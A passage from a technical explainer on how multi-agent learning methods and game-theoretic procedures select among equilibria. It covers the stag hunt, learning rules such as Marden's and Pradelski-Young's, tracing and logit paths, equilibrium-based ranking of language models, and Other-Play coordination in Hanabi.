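The own-learning term made no difference on its own, and the gap between 32% and 37% is within sampling error. In a separate test, strengthening the correction raised the share of starting points that led to cooperation from 29.8% with no correction to 62.8% with the strongest one. But at the standard strength, most starting points still led to joint Hare, and those that Meta-MAPG switched to cooperation lay mainly along the original boundary between the two basins.

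The peer-learning term doesn't disappear at an equilibrium, so leaving it on can pull the agents to a nearby point that isn't an equilibrium of the original game. Shcherbinin and colleagues propose keeping the term on until the agents have had time to enter the payoff-dominant equilibrium's basin of attraction, then switching it off or shrinking it quickly. Ordinary policy gradient then converges to the equilibrium, provided the agents are already close enough.

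The schedule matters more for the proof than for the results so far. Over 80 runs in the stag hunt, agents cooperated 31.25% of the time without the correction, 41.25% with a permanent correction, and 42.5% with a scheduled one. The last two rates are too close to tell apart.

The gains largely disappeared with neural networks. In the Overcooked kitchen where two cooks depend on each other, the average return was 4.77 with the peer-learning term alone, 3.10 without any correction, and 2.71 with both terms. But nearly all of the 4.77 came from one run that scored 117, and the other 24 averaged about 0.1. With the schedule, none of 25 runs learned the task. In a neural version of the prisoner's dilemma, every method ended in mutual defection.

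The outside criterion that defines the target equilibrium only determines which runs count as successes and doesn't affect the updates. The agents move toward joint Stag because the peer-learning term happens to point that way in the stag hunt, and the proof that this term enlarges joint Stag's basin of attraction assumes that it does. The method has no setting for choosing a different equilibrium. It also requires each agent to model how the others learn, which is much easier when one engineer trains them all.

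### Content and discontent agents

Game theorists have approached the problem by designing how agents make mistakes. Log-linear learning, which makes a mistake rarer the more payoff it loses, settles on joint Hare. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) instead makes an agent more willing to settle when its payoff is higher.

Their motivating example is a wind farm. Each turbine affects the wind that reaches the others, in ways engineers understand poorly, and no turbine can observe what the others are doing. An agent therefore uses only its own actions and payoffs, which the designer scales to lie between 0 and 1. It remembers a benchmark action and the payoff that came with it, and it has one of two moods:

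- A content agent almost always repeats its benchmark action. It tries something else with the tiny probability ε*ᶜ*, where *c* is larger than the number of agents.
- A discontent agent picks an action at random every time.

A content agent stays content if it repeats its benchmark action and gets its benchmark payoff. In every other case, it accepts its latest action and payoff as its new benchmark with probability ε^(1 − payoff) and is then content. Otherwise it is discontent.

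Dividing the stag hunt's payoffs by 5 gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. When one of two content hunters experiments, the partner's payoff changes, and both will very probably become discontent. This is about equally rare at joint Stag and joint Hare, but discontent hunters settle more easily on joint Stag. Both accept joint Stag with probability ε^0.2 × ε^0.2 = ε^0.4, and joint Hare with probability ε^0.6 × ε^0.6 = ε^1.2. With ε at 0.01, they are about 40 times as likely to settle on joint Stag as on joint Hare.

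In general, the exponent is the number of agents minus the sum of their payoffs, so as ε goes to zero, the agents spend almost all their time at the joint action with the largest total payoff. Marden and colleagues prove this for every game in which no group of agents is cut off from the influence of the rest.

The joint action with the largest total payoff need not be an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule selects mutual cooperation, with a total payoff of 6. An agent that tries defecting earns more at first, but its partner then becomes discontent and starts acting at random, and the defector usually becomes discontent too. Cooperation lasts because the designer installed the same rule in both agents.

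Agents also have to experiment extremely rarely. With ten agents and ε at 0.01, each would experiment less than once in 10²⁰ periods, so a group that settled on a bad outcome would in practice stay there.

*Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* (Pradelski and Young, 2010) describes a related rule that selects only among equilibria. A content agent keeps the result of an experiment only if its payoff has risen, so it tends to abandon any action that isn't a best reply. The agent also has two intermediate moods, which it enters when its payoff changes but its own action has not. If the payoff falls, the agent becomes watchful, and it becomes discontent only if the payoff is still low in the next period. If the payoff rises, the agent becomes hopeful, and it raises its benchmark if the payoff is still high in the next period.

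This rule selects the equilibrium with the largest sum of payoffs in almost every game that has an equilibrium in pure strategies. In the stag hunt it leads to joint Stag, but in the prisoner's dilemma it leads to mutual defection, the only equilibrium. If a game has no pure equilibrium, the rule favours outcomes that combine a large total payoff with a small gain from deviating. Here "selects" means that the agents spend a high proportion of their time at the equilibrium, though they still leave it occasionally. Yakov Babichenko proved that no finite-memory rule that uses only an agent's own payoffs can guarantee convergence in every game.

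### The same rules in games with many steps

Zhang and colleagues applied such rules to stochastic games. For each state, a critic estimates the long-run value of each joint action to each agent. These values form a payoff table, and the agents apply a rule for one-step games to it.

The tables change as the agents learn, which complicates the proof. Zhang and colleagues work backwards from the last step. Its payoffs are fixed, so the agents' long-run behaviour there follows from known results for one-step games. The values at the step before then settle too, and so on back to the start. As a result, log-linear learning maximises the potential function in stochastic games that have one. The rule of Marden and colleagues leads to the largest total reward, and the rule of Pradelski and Young leads to the equilibrium with the largest total reward.

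Log-linear learning and the rule of Marden and colleagues were tested in a stag hunt with two stages. The hunters catch the stag only if both choose Stag at both stages, and they then receive 3.75 each. Catching a hare takes one stage, and hunters who both choose Hare receive 1 each. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates, log-linear learning moved towards Hare and the rule of Marden and colleagues moved towards Stag, with the rest of the training kept the same.

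The extension requires agents to observe one another's actions and store a value for every joint action, whereas part of the original rule's appeal was that the wind turbines needed only their own payoffs. The theorems also describe only the limit of endless training, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how quickly learning converges.

In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026) reduce what agents exchange to one bit each per round. The agents try out joint strategies at random, and each signals whether it is content. An agent can signal content only if it couldn't gain more than a set tolerance by deviating, and the higher its payoff, the more often it does so. The agents then commit to the joint strategy that most often made everyone content.

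Suppose the tolerance is zero and the probability that an agent signals content doubles with every extra unit of payoff. Both hunters then signal content 16 times as often at joint Stag, where their payoffs total 8, as at joint Hare, where they total 4. They are never both content at a mismatch, because each could gain by switching. In the prisoner's dilemma, a tolerance of 2 is enough to allow both agents to be content with mutual cooperation, since a defector gains 5 − 3 = 2.

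Kiremitci and colleagues prove that the expected total loss compared with the best equilibrium grows only logarithmically with time, apart from approximation errors. But the agents have to sample every joint strategy, and even two agents with two actions in each of ten states have about a million.

### Changing the rewards

An engineer who sets the rewards can also make the better equilibrium easier to reach. In 2017 Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer proposed using prosocial rewards in stag hunts, giving an agent credit for its partner's payoff as well as its own.

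If both hunters value the average of the two payoffs, each should choose Stag when the partner does so with probability above 1/6, as calculated earlier. Policy-gradient learners then reach joint Stag from 94% of starting points, compared with 22% for selfish ones. If only one hunter is prosocial, they still reach it from 65% of starting points, including the usual one where both choose at random. The prosocial hunter moves towards Stag first, and once it chooses Stag with probability above 2/3, its selfish partner does better by choosing Stag too.

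Joint Stag is an equilibrium of the original game, so it survives if the engineer later restores the original rewards. Prosocial agents also learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but they would start defecting again once the original rewards returned. In common-payoff games such as the Climbing game, prosocial rewards change nothing.

Reward randomisation, which Zhenggang Tang and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains agents on many versions of a game with randomly altered payoffs. The engineer then tests the resulting policies in the original game and continues training the best ones there.

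Suppose the payoff for hunting stag alone is drawn uniformly from −4 to 4, and the other payoffs stay the same. Two agents that start at random learn to hunt stag whenever this payoff is above 1, which happens in 3 draws out of 8. Ten draws therefore produce at least one pair of stag hunters more than 99% of the time. In the original game, these agents earn 4 each, and neither gains by switching alone. The method works only if the engineer alters the right payoffs and can recognise the better result.

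### The largest sum is not payoff dominance

Many of these papers describe their target as "Pareto-optimal", but they define the term differently. Christianos and colleagues use the standard definition, under which an outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. Zhang and colleagues use the term for the outcome with the largest sum of payoffs. If one equilibrium payoff-dominates all the others, it also has the largest sum among the equilibria. The two definitions can favor different equilibria when players disagree about which one is better.

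In the game where joint A gives the players 16 and 1 and joint B gives them 5 each, both outcomes are Pareto-optimal by the standard definition, and neither payoff-dominates the other. Choosing the outcome with the largest sum of payoffs selects A, by 17 to 10, but this result depends on how the designer scales the payoffs. Dividing both players' payoffs by 20 to fit them between 0 and 1 keeps A ahead. Dividing player 1's by 20 and player 2's by 6, so that each player's highest payoff is close to 1, puts B ahead, by 1.08 to 0.97. Pradelski and Young acknowledge that their rule implicitly compares one player's welfare with another's. Harsanyi and Selten's product rule avoids such comparisons.

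*Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) maximises the sum of the agents' payoffs while limiting each agent's regret, meaning what it could have gained by acting differently. The limits are meant to discourage lopsided outcomes, but they wouldn't rule out joint A, because the player who gets 1 there would get 0 by deviating alone and so has no regret.

Other criteria give more weight to the player who does worse. Kiremitci and colleagues' method lets the designer maximise the product of the payoffs, which selects B by 25 to 16. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, design a process that favours the equilibrium with the highest minimum payoff, which is again B. Each player tests its beliefs about the others against what it observes and replaces them if they fail. Players also occasionally replace beliefs that pass, more often when their payoffs are low.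 The worst-off player is therefore the most likely to upset an outcome, so the outcomes that last are those where this player does best.

The table shows where each method leads in three games.

| Method | Stag hunt | 16 and 1, or 5 each | Prisoner's dilemma, played once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism about partners | Both hunt stag | Players choose differently and get 0 | Both defect |
| Prosocial rewards for both | Both hunt stag | 16 and 1 | Both cooperate |
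| Marden and colleagues | Both hunt stag | 16 and 1 | Both cooperate |
| Pradelski and Young | Both hunt stag | 16 and 1 | Both defect |
| Kiremitci and colleagues, with the product and no tolerance | Both hunt stag | 5 each | Both defect |
| Wang and Wu | Both hunt stag | 5 each | Both defect |

All of them solve the stag hunt, so success there does little to show which one an engineer should use elsewhere.

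### When the players' gain is someone else's loss

An outcome that every player prefers may still be bad for people outside the game. Wang and Wu apply their process to repeated Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce in each period. If each firm considers only the current period, the firms reach an equilibrium with moderate profits. They could all earn more by producing less and keeping prices high. Firms that remember recent market conditions can sustain this because they can respond when a rival raises its output.

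Wang and Wu prove that if the firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe the market accurately enough, every stochastically stable outcome gives each firm a higher profit than ordinary competition would. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to those of a monopoly. Lengthening the firms' memory never lowers the minimum payoff that the process selects. Nobody has to program the firms to collude, since it is enough that the firm earning least is the most likely to try something new. Customers pay the higher prices, and their losses don't appear in any player's payoff.

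## Is the tracing idea used to compute equilibria in multi-agent systems?

When a game's payoffs are known, a program can compute an equilibrium and assign each agent its part, so the agents don't have to learn one. Tracing seems suited to this because it turns a prior into a single equilibrium, and several programs follow paths of this kind. However, they handle only fairly small games. For larger games, researchers use a version that follows a different path and can end at a different equilibrium.

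### The cost of following the path

Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, proved that finding the equilibrium that linear tracing selects is PSPACE-complete, even with two players. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. Because the tracing problem is PSPACE-complete, a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

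Finding just any equilibrium is also hard, but it belongs to an easier class of problems called PPAD. Suppose a huge number of points are joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into and one out of each point, so that the arrows form separate lines. Finding an equilibrium is like finding the end of any line, and a proposed answer is easy to check. But tracing requires finding the end of the line that starts at a given point, and there is no known quick way to check that a proposed end point is on that line. Following the line could mean passing through up to 2¹⁰⁰ points if their labels have 100 binary digits.

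The theorem covers games that have many actions per player and payoffs that encode such a line. The path starts from a simple game in which each player's first action always pays 1 and the others pay 0. Goldberg and colleagues extend the result to paths that start from a uniform prior by giving each player an extra action that the player would never choose, but that changes the opponent's best reply to random play. The proofs don't cover the bicentric prior or the full 1988 procedure with its payoff comparisons.

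This is a worst case, and the earlier 2×2 traces took only a few lines of arithmetic. But Harsanyi and Selten's players must each find the solution separately, by reasoning alone, and in the hard games neither could be expected to finish. Goldberg and colleagues construct paths of this general kind that reverse direction exponentially many times, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that *t* measures the players' growing confidence.

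### Tracing in stochastic games

In a stochastic game, the other players' actions affect the next state as well as the current payoff. P. Jean-Jacques Herings and Ronald Peeters therefore extended linear tracing in *Stationary equilibria in stochastic games* (2004). Their procedure is used to find a stationary equilibrium, in which each player's choice depends only on the current state. In this version, *t* mixes the probabilities of the next state in the same way as the payoffs.

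At the start of the path, the others follow the prior in every state, so standard single-agent methods can solve each player's planning problem.

In *The Logarithmic Stochastic Tracing Procedure*, Eibelshäuser, Klockmann and colleagues added logarithmic terms to the tracing procedure, as Harsanyi had done for one-step games. The terms make the path smooth and guarantee that it reaches an equilibrium in all finite games with discounted future rewards, where the earlier guarantee covered almost all of them. *An Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Games* also uses logarithms and, unlike the linear version, doesn't need to change equations along the path.

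Eibelshäuser and colleagues timed their program on random games whose payoffs took one of eleven values between 0 and 1. The table shows some of the largest games.

| States | Players | Actions per player | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2 | 2 | 49 minutes |
| 100 | 2 | 8 | 56 minutes |
| 50 | 3 | 8 | 1 hour 4 minutes |
| 20 | 5 | 8 | 51 minutes |
| 200 | 5 | 2 | 6 hours 40 minutes |

Fewer than 1% of the runs failed at the program's default settings, so typical games are much easier than the worst case. But these games are small compared with those that reinforcement learners play. In the longer stag hunt that Gonzales and colleagues used, two agents on a 9 × 9 grid have 6,480 possible arrangements if they can't share a square, before counting the positions of the stag and hare tokens. The program also needs every payoff and transition probability as input, whereas learning agents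 can work from experience.

The free package sGameSolver includes this method and one based on the logit equilibrium, explained below. Its developers find the logit method more robust, but they say tracing has the advantage that users can run it from many priors to look for several equilibria and estimate each one's basin of attraction. In the stag hunt, linear tracing leads to joint Stag from 1/6 of all priors, so a search from 24 random priors would miss joint Stag only about 1% of the time. It would almost certainly miss the mixed equilibrium, which is unstable, because the basin of an unstable equilibrium shrinks to a single point, according to sGameSolver's *Log Tracing*.

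Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory fixes the prior so that tracing leads to one equilibrium, whereas users of the software vary the prior to see how many equilibria there are.

### The logit path

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the logit equilibrium in 1995. It assumes that players make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. A player chooses action *a* with probability

*e*^(λ*u*(*a*)) / Σ *e*^(λ*u*(*b*)),

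where *u*(*a*) is the action's average payoff given what the others do, and the sum runs over all the player's actions *b*. Machine-learning researchers call this formula the softmax. When λ is 0, the player chooses at random. As λ grows, the player comes closer to always choosing a best reply. In a logit equilibrium, every player follows the formula and responds to the probabilities that the others actually use.

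In the stag hunt, both hunters choose Stag with the same probability *p*. Stag's advantage over Hare is 3*p* − 2, so *p* must equal 1 / (1 + *e*^(−λ(3*p* − 2))). Solving this for increasing λ gives the following path from random play.

| λ | Probability of Stag |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.02 |

The path ends with both players choosing Hare. *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection* (Zhang, 2012) explains that for almost every game, the path from random play leads to a single Nash equilibrium, the limiting logit equilibrium. The stag hunt's other two equilibria lie on a separate branch, which exists only when λ is above about 3.1. sGameSolver's *Computing QRE for multiple lambdas* plots the path for a stag hunt with payoffs 10, 8, 5 and 1. Deviation losses in that game are twice as large, so the same probabilities occur at half the λ.

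Log-linear learning uses the same formula, with λ equal to minus the logarithm of ε. But a log-linear learner responds to the others' last actions, while a player in a logit equilibrium responds to the probabilities with which they choose their actions. In deep reinforcement learning, an agent that maximises its average payoff plus an entropy bonus of weight τ also chooses by the logit formula, with λ = 1/τ. If an engineer reduces the bonus slowly enough for the agents to settle at each level, the agents follow the logit path.

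### Does the logit path lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium?

In symmetric 2×2 games, the path leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. The risk-dominant action is the better reply to a partner who chooses each action with probability 1/2, so once λ is above 0, both players choose it with probability above 1/2. That probability can never return to 1/2 as λ grows, because the risk-dominant action would still be the better reply there and the formula would give it a probability above 1/2.

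In *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (2005), Theodore Turocy made the broader claim that in 2×2 games, the path reaches the risk-dominant equilibrium whenever the noisy responses satisfy a monotonicity condition. In *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, Zhang and Hofbauer (2016) found that these methods need not select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

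The game with payoffs of 16 and 1 for joint A and 5 each for joint B supports Zhang and Hofbauer. Against random play, player 1 averages 5.5 more from A than from B, while player 2 averages only 2 more from B than from A. Player 1 has more at stake and so makes fewer mistakes. By λ = 0.3, player 1 chooses A with probability 0.84, just enough to make A the better reply for player 2 too. The path ends at joint A, although joint B is risk-dominant.

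Dividing player 1's payoffs by ten makes the logit path end at joint B, so the path depends on the scale of each player's payoffs, as policy-gradient learning does.

The form of the noise matters too. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* (Friedman and Mauersberger, 2022) considers all noise under which players respond to payoffs by the same rule and those with more at stake make fewer mistakes. For some coordination games, all such rules select the same equilibrium. Without such restrictions, noisy responses can explain almost any behaviour, which is the difficulty Bergin and Lipman found with random mistakes.

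For larger games, there is no general theorem that the logit path reaches the risk-dominant equilibrium, though it may do so in particular cases. In the Climbing game, for example, the path runs from random play to joint B, where the payoff is 7 rather than the maximum of 11. The trace from the bicentric prior also ended at joint B.

### Many players and many moves

A payoff table grows quickly with the number of players. Seven players with 21 actions each have about 1.8 billion joint actions, and the table needs seven payoffs for each one. *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (Gemp, 2021) describes a method that follows the logit path without storing the whole table.

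At each stage, the method measures how much the players could gain on average by deviating and changes their strategies to reduce this gain, estimating the change from a sample of the payoffs. The gain, adjusted for the noise, is zero at a logit equilibrium. As the noise falls, the strategies should stay close to the path and approach the limiting logit equilibrium.

In experiments, the method approximated a unique equilibrium in games with up to seven players and 21 actions, far larger than earlier algorithms could solve. But the sampled adjustments are biased, so the method is not guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium or stay on the right path.

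The number of strategies also grows rapidly in games with several moves. A player who may face ten two-way decisions has only 20 individual moves but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strategies, since each strategy is a complete plan for all ten decisions. Hou (2026), in *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, reformulates the logit equilibrium in terms of sequences of moves, which avoids listing every plan.

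### Ranking language models as a game

*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) applies the logit path to a practical selection problem. Public leaderboards often have users choose the better of two models' answers to the same prompt, then use these choices to rate the models with Elo, a system from chess. The rating reflects average performance, so it depends on which prompts users submit most often. If many prompts test the same skill, a developer can raise a model's rating by improving that skill and neglecting the others.

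Liu and colleagues instead treat evaluation as a three-player game. A prompt player chooses a prompt, and two other players, the king and the rebel, each choose a model. A judge compares the two models' answers and gives the king a payoff between −1 and 1. The rebel gets the negative of that payoff and the prompt player gets its absolute value, so the prompt player earns more from prompts that clearly separate the models. If the king and rebel choose the same model, the king and prompt player get 0 and the rebel gets −1. This penalty discourages an equilibrium in which both choose the same strong model and the prompt player has no reason to prefer one prompt over another.

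A model's rating is what the king would gain or lose by always choosing that model while the other players keep to their equilibrium strategies. Any model the king uses in the equilibrium has a rating of 0, up to approximation errors, and the other models have ratings of 0 or below.

The ratings depend on which equilibrium one uses. Liu and colleagues tested the method on 500 prompts and 17 models and found 80 equilibria in pure strategies alone. In each of these, the prompt player chooses a single prompt, so the whole ranking would depend on that prompt.

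They therefore approximate the limiting logit equilibrium by annealing, which means starting with high noise and reducing it in steps. The temperature τ = 1/λ starts at 1. After every 250 updates, the program multiplies τ by 0.95 if the players are close enough to a logit equilibrium. It stops when τ reaches 0.01, or earlier if no player could gain more than 0.001 by deviating. Reaching 0.01 takes 90 reductions and at least 22,500 updates.

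### Copies of the same action

The logit path's starting point depends on how many copies of each action are listed, which is a weakness for this purpose. The path starts from uniformly random play, so with one copy of A and *b* copies of B, a player initially chooses B with total probability *b*/(1 + *b*) instead of 1/2.

In the stag hunt, listing Stag three times for both hunters changes the outcome, even though their real options stay the same. Each hunter now starts by hunting stag with probability 3/4, above the 2/3 threshold, so Stag is the better reply from the start and the path leads to joint Stag instead of joint Hare. Harsanyi and Selten's theory can also be sensitive to duplicate strategies.

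Liu and colleagues solve this by changing the starting point. Shannon entropy, the usual measure of how random a strategy is, is highest when every listed action has the same probability. They replace it with affinity entropy, which accounts for how similar the actions are. When any two actions are either exact copies or completely different, their version adds up the probabilities within each group of copies, squares the totals, and subtracts the squares from 1. With three copies of Stag and one of Hare, it is 1 − *s*² − *h*², where *s* is the total probability of Stag and *h* that of Hare. It is highest when both are 1/2, however the hunter divides *s* among the copies. Starting there and weighting the logit formula to match restores the original path to joint Hare.

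The method detects copies by comparing only a player's own payoffs from two actions across everything the other players could do, which can produce false matches. For example, the prompt player gets the same payoff from a prompt on which model X beats model Y as from one on which Y beats X by the same margin. If this were true for every pair of models, the method would treat the two prompts as copies even though they favour opposite models. Harsanyi and Selten's rule for merging actions has the same weakness.

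In the experiment, Liu and colleagues added copies of prompts that were especially bad for the top-ranked model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its Elo rank had fallen sharply by 250 copies, but it still came first in the equilibrium ranking with 500. When they changed the copies' payoffs slightly, so that the copies were no longer exact, the equilibrium ranking changed only gradually. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, so the experiment is better evidence that the equilibrium ranking is stable than that Gemini deserved first place.

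### Is the selected equilibrium risk-dominant?

Liu and colleagues describe their selected equilibrium as risk-dominant. To check this, they found 127 other mixed equilibria with clearly different ratings. They calculated the payoff each player would get from playing its part of each equilibrium if the other players picked among all 128 at random. Then, over 10,000 steps, they shifted the players' beliefs about one another towards the equilibria with higher payoffs. The equilibrium from the logit path had the highest total payoff across players under the final beliefs.

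This supports the claim that the equilibrium is safe if the players miscoordinate, but it isn't a test of Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance. The check doesn't use the bicentric prior or the tracing procedure, and it leaves out the 80 equilibria in unmixed strategies. It also adds up payoffs across players, which the product rule does not do. In the game where joint A gives the players 16 and 1 and joint B gives them 5 each, the check would select A, although B is risk-dominant. With random beliefs, the players' payoffs add up to 8.5 for A and 5 for B, and the gradual shift in beliefs also leads to A.

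Liu and colleagues justify their choice of path by saying that methods of this kind reach risk-dominant equilibria in some general settings, which they call a Nobel-winning result of Harsanyi and Selten. This overstates what Harsanyi and Selten proved. In general games, they define risk dominance by tracing from the bicentric prior, so it isn't a theorem that tracing finds the risk-dominant equilibrium. They did prove that the product rule follows from their axioms in 2×2 games, but that result doesn't cover a path that starts from random play and reduces noise. Their Nobel Prize was for other work.

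### Zero-sum games don't need a selection rule

Many well-known successes of game-playing AI come from two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. These games can have several equilibria, but the equilibria are interchangeable. Every equilibrium strategy of player 1 guarantees player 1 an average payoff of at least *v*, where *v* is the same for all equilibria, and every equilibrium strategy of player 2 holds player 1 to at most *v*. So if the players choose strategies from different equilibria, player 1 still averages exactly *v*, and neither player can gain by deviating.

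Duplicates don't distort ratings here. If Rock is listed twice in rock-paper-scissors, a player can split its one-third probability between the copies in any way without changing the result. In 2018, David Balduzzi and colleagues used this property to rate AI agents through a zero-sum game between agents and tasks. The three-player game of Liu and colleagues does not have this property.

### Fixing the equilibrium by assumption or by entropy

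Outside zero-sum games, some methods assume that the agents agree on an equilibrium. Hu and Wellman proved that Nash-Q converges if every payoff table that arises during learning has a suitable equilibrium and all the agents use it. Such an equilibrium must either give every agent its highest possible payoff or make each agent better off if others deviate. The stag hunt has both kinds. Joint Stag pays each hunter the maximum of 4, and a hunter at joint Hare gets 3 instead of 2 if the other deviates. The proof therefore holds if all the agents always value the game at 4 or all always value it at 2, but it doesn't explain how they would choose between the two.

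Another approach replaces Nash equilibrium with coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared device draws a joint action at random and tells each player their part. The device's probabilities form an equilibrium if no player would gain on average by ignoring the device and always taking one fixed action. Mixing two such equilibria gives another, so exactly one has the highest entropy. This one is much easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium.

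But the unique equilibrium isn't necessarily good for the players. In the maximum-entropy equilibrium of the stag hunt, both players hunt stag 37% of the time, both hunt hare 26%, and they choose different animals 37%. Each gets an average payoff of about 2.55, even less than the 8/3 from the mixed Nash equilibrium. The agents also need a shared random device while they play.

Maximum entropy is also sensitive to copies, including when it is used to select a Nash equilibrium. Liu and colleagues give the example of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each swerves or goes straight. With the payoffs they use, the equilibrium with the highest entropy has each driver swerve with probability 11/12. Listing Straight twice for both drivers makes this the equilibrium with the lowest entropy, because a driver who always goes straight can now split that choice evenly between the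 two copies. The ranking of language models under correlated equilibrium therefore also uses affinity entropy, and it leaves the top three models tied.

### α-Rank and policy-space response oracles

Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced α-Rank in 2019 to rank strategies without finding a Nash equilibrium. In their model, each player is represented by a population, and most of the time everyone in a population uses the same strategy. Occasionally a new strategy appears and either spreads through the population or dies out. The number α determines how strongly payoffs affect whether it spreads. α-Rank ranks strategies by the share of time the populations spend using them.

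In the stag hunt, a population that leaves joint Stag loses 1 and one that leaves joint Hare loses 2, so under α-Rank with large α the populations spend nearly all their time hunting hare. Joint Hare is also the risk-dominant equilibrium, but α-Rank doesn't always favour the risk-dominant one. Suppose the players' deviation losses are 2 and 9 at one equilibrium and 3 each at the other. The first is risk-dominant because the product of its losses is larger, 18 against 9, but α-Rank favours the second because the first is easier to leave, since one player loses only 2 by doing so.

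Policy-space response oracles, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, combine equilibrium computation with reinforcement learning. The engineer starts with a few policies for each player and plays them against one another to fill in a payoff table. A procedure called the meta-solver assigns probabilities to the policies. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy for each player to do well against that mixture. The engineer adds the new policies to the table and repeats the process.

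The meta-solver determines which opponents the next policies train against, so engineers choose it to suit the game. A Nash equilibrium works well in two-player zero-sum games, where it doesn't matter which one the solver finds. For other games, researchers have used α-Rank. In 2021, Luke Marris and colleagues proposed using correlated equilibria and selecting one by a measure of spread similar to entropy.

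Even a meta-solver that applied payoff dominance could choose only among policies already in the table. If the first policies all hunt hare, the best reply is also to hunt hare, so training never adds a policy that hunts stag. The solver then has only one equilibrium to choose.

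## Can agents trained separately settle on the same equilibrium?

Most of the methods described so far assume that one engineer trains all the agents or tells them which equilibrium to play. But each car manufacturer trains its own agents, which first meet other manufacturers' agents on the road. If a game has several equally good equilibria, these agents may have learned different ones.

### Conventions that work only with the training partner

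Engineers usually train cooperative agents by self-play, in which one algorithm controls all the players and improves their policies together. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when agents from separate training runs play together. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players give each other hints about the colour or rank of cards and try to build five coloured stacks in rank order. A perfect score is 25.

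Agents trained with the SAD algorithm averaged 23.97 with their own training partners and 2.52 with agents from other SAD runs. One agent hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as a signal to play the second card.

Both readings are conventions in the philosopher David Lewis's sense, self-sustaining regularities that settle a coordination problem with several possible solutions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) applies Lewis's idea to Hanabi agents. Self-play rewards any convention that both players follow, so chance events early in training can determine which one they adopt. A partner who knows only the rules of the game cannot work out which convention that is.

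Harsanyi and Selten's players cannot rely on such conventions, because the theory's postulate of endogenous expectations requires the solution to follow from the game's structure alone. This rules out joint training, custom and past play. In return, two people who apply the theory to the same game get the same answer even if they have never met.

### Respecting a symmetry

*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of symmetry that goes back to Nash. A symmetry is a relabelling of the players, their actions or both. It must assign all of one player's actions to the same new player, who must get the same payoffs from the relabelled actions as the old player got from the originals. In the stag hunt, swapping the two hunters is a symmetry, but swapping Stag and Hare isn't, because it would turn payoffs of 4 into 2.

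Strategies respect a symmetry of a game if the symmetry's relabelling of players and actions leaves the strategies unchanged. Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium that respects all the game's symmetries.

This equilibrium can be a poor one, as in the battle of the sexes, where swapping both the people and the places leaves the game unchanged. If the payoffs for meeting are 3 and 1, each person goes to their own favourite place with probability 3/4 in the symmetric equilibrium. They meet 3/8 of the time and each gets 3/4 on average, while either pure equilibrium would give even the less favoured person 1. Choosing the place by a coin toss would give each person 2 on average, but both would have to see the toss.

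Ignoring the symmetry can be worse. In Tewolde and colleagues' version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and the other loses 1. Each gets 0 if both swerve and loses 10 if both go straight. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 0.9 and loses 0.1 on average. (The paper prints this as a gain of 0.1.) If each driver instead plays their part in their preferred equilibrium, both go straight and each loses 10.

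### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues use the term "zero-shot coordination" for cooperating with a partner one has never trained with. They ask which learning rule independent developers should agree on if the developers cannot share policies and have no common names for a game's actions. They propose Other-Play.

Let *J*(π₁, π₂) be the expected reward when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. Self-play maximises *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-Play maximises

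the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ of the game,

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after the relabelling φ. In practice, the program gives each agent its own random relabelling of the game in every training episode, and then trains the agents as usual.

In the earlier game, nine levers give a reward of 1 and a tenth gives 0.9. If both policies always pull the third lever, they receive 1 in self-play. Other-Play randomly relabels the nine equivalent levers for one partner, so the two policies match only one time in nine and their average reward falls to 1/9. The 0.9 lever keeps its label, so policies that pull it still receive 0.9. In the experiments, Other-Play agents chose this lever and also coordinated with agents from other runs. Self-play agents received 1 in training but failed to coordinate with new partners.

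Harsanyi and Selten's procedure also selects the 0.9 lever, and both it and Other-Play choose the safe outcome worth 2 in the Penalty game. Other-Play makes these choices by maximising a single average, without comparing candidate equilibria or using the tracing procedure. However, it changes only the objective, so it doesn't help agents reach a good equilibrium that they would otherwise miss. The Climbing game has only the trivial symmetry, so Other-Play and self-play have the same objective there.

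In Hanabi, any permutation of the five colours leaves the game unchanged, which gives 120 symmetries. The table shows the average scores.

| Training method | With training partner | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
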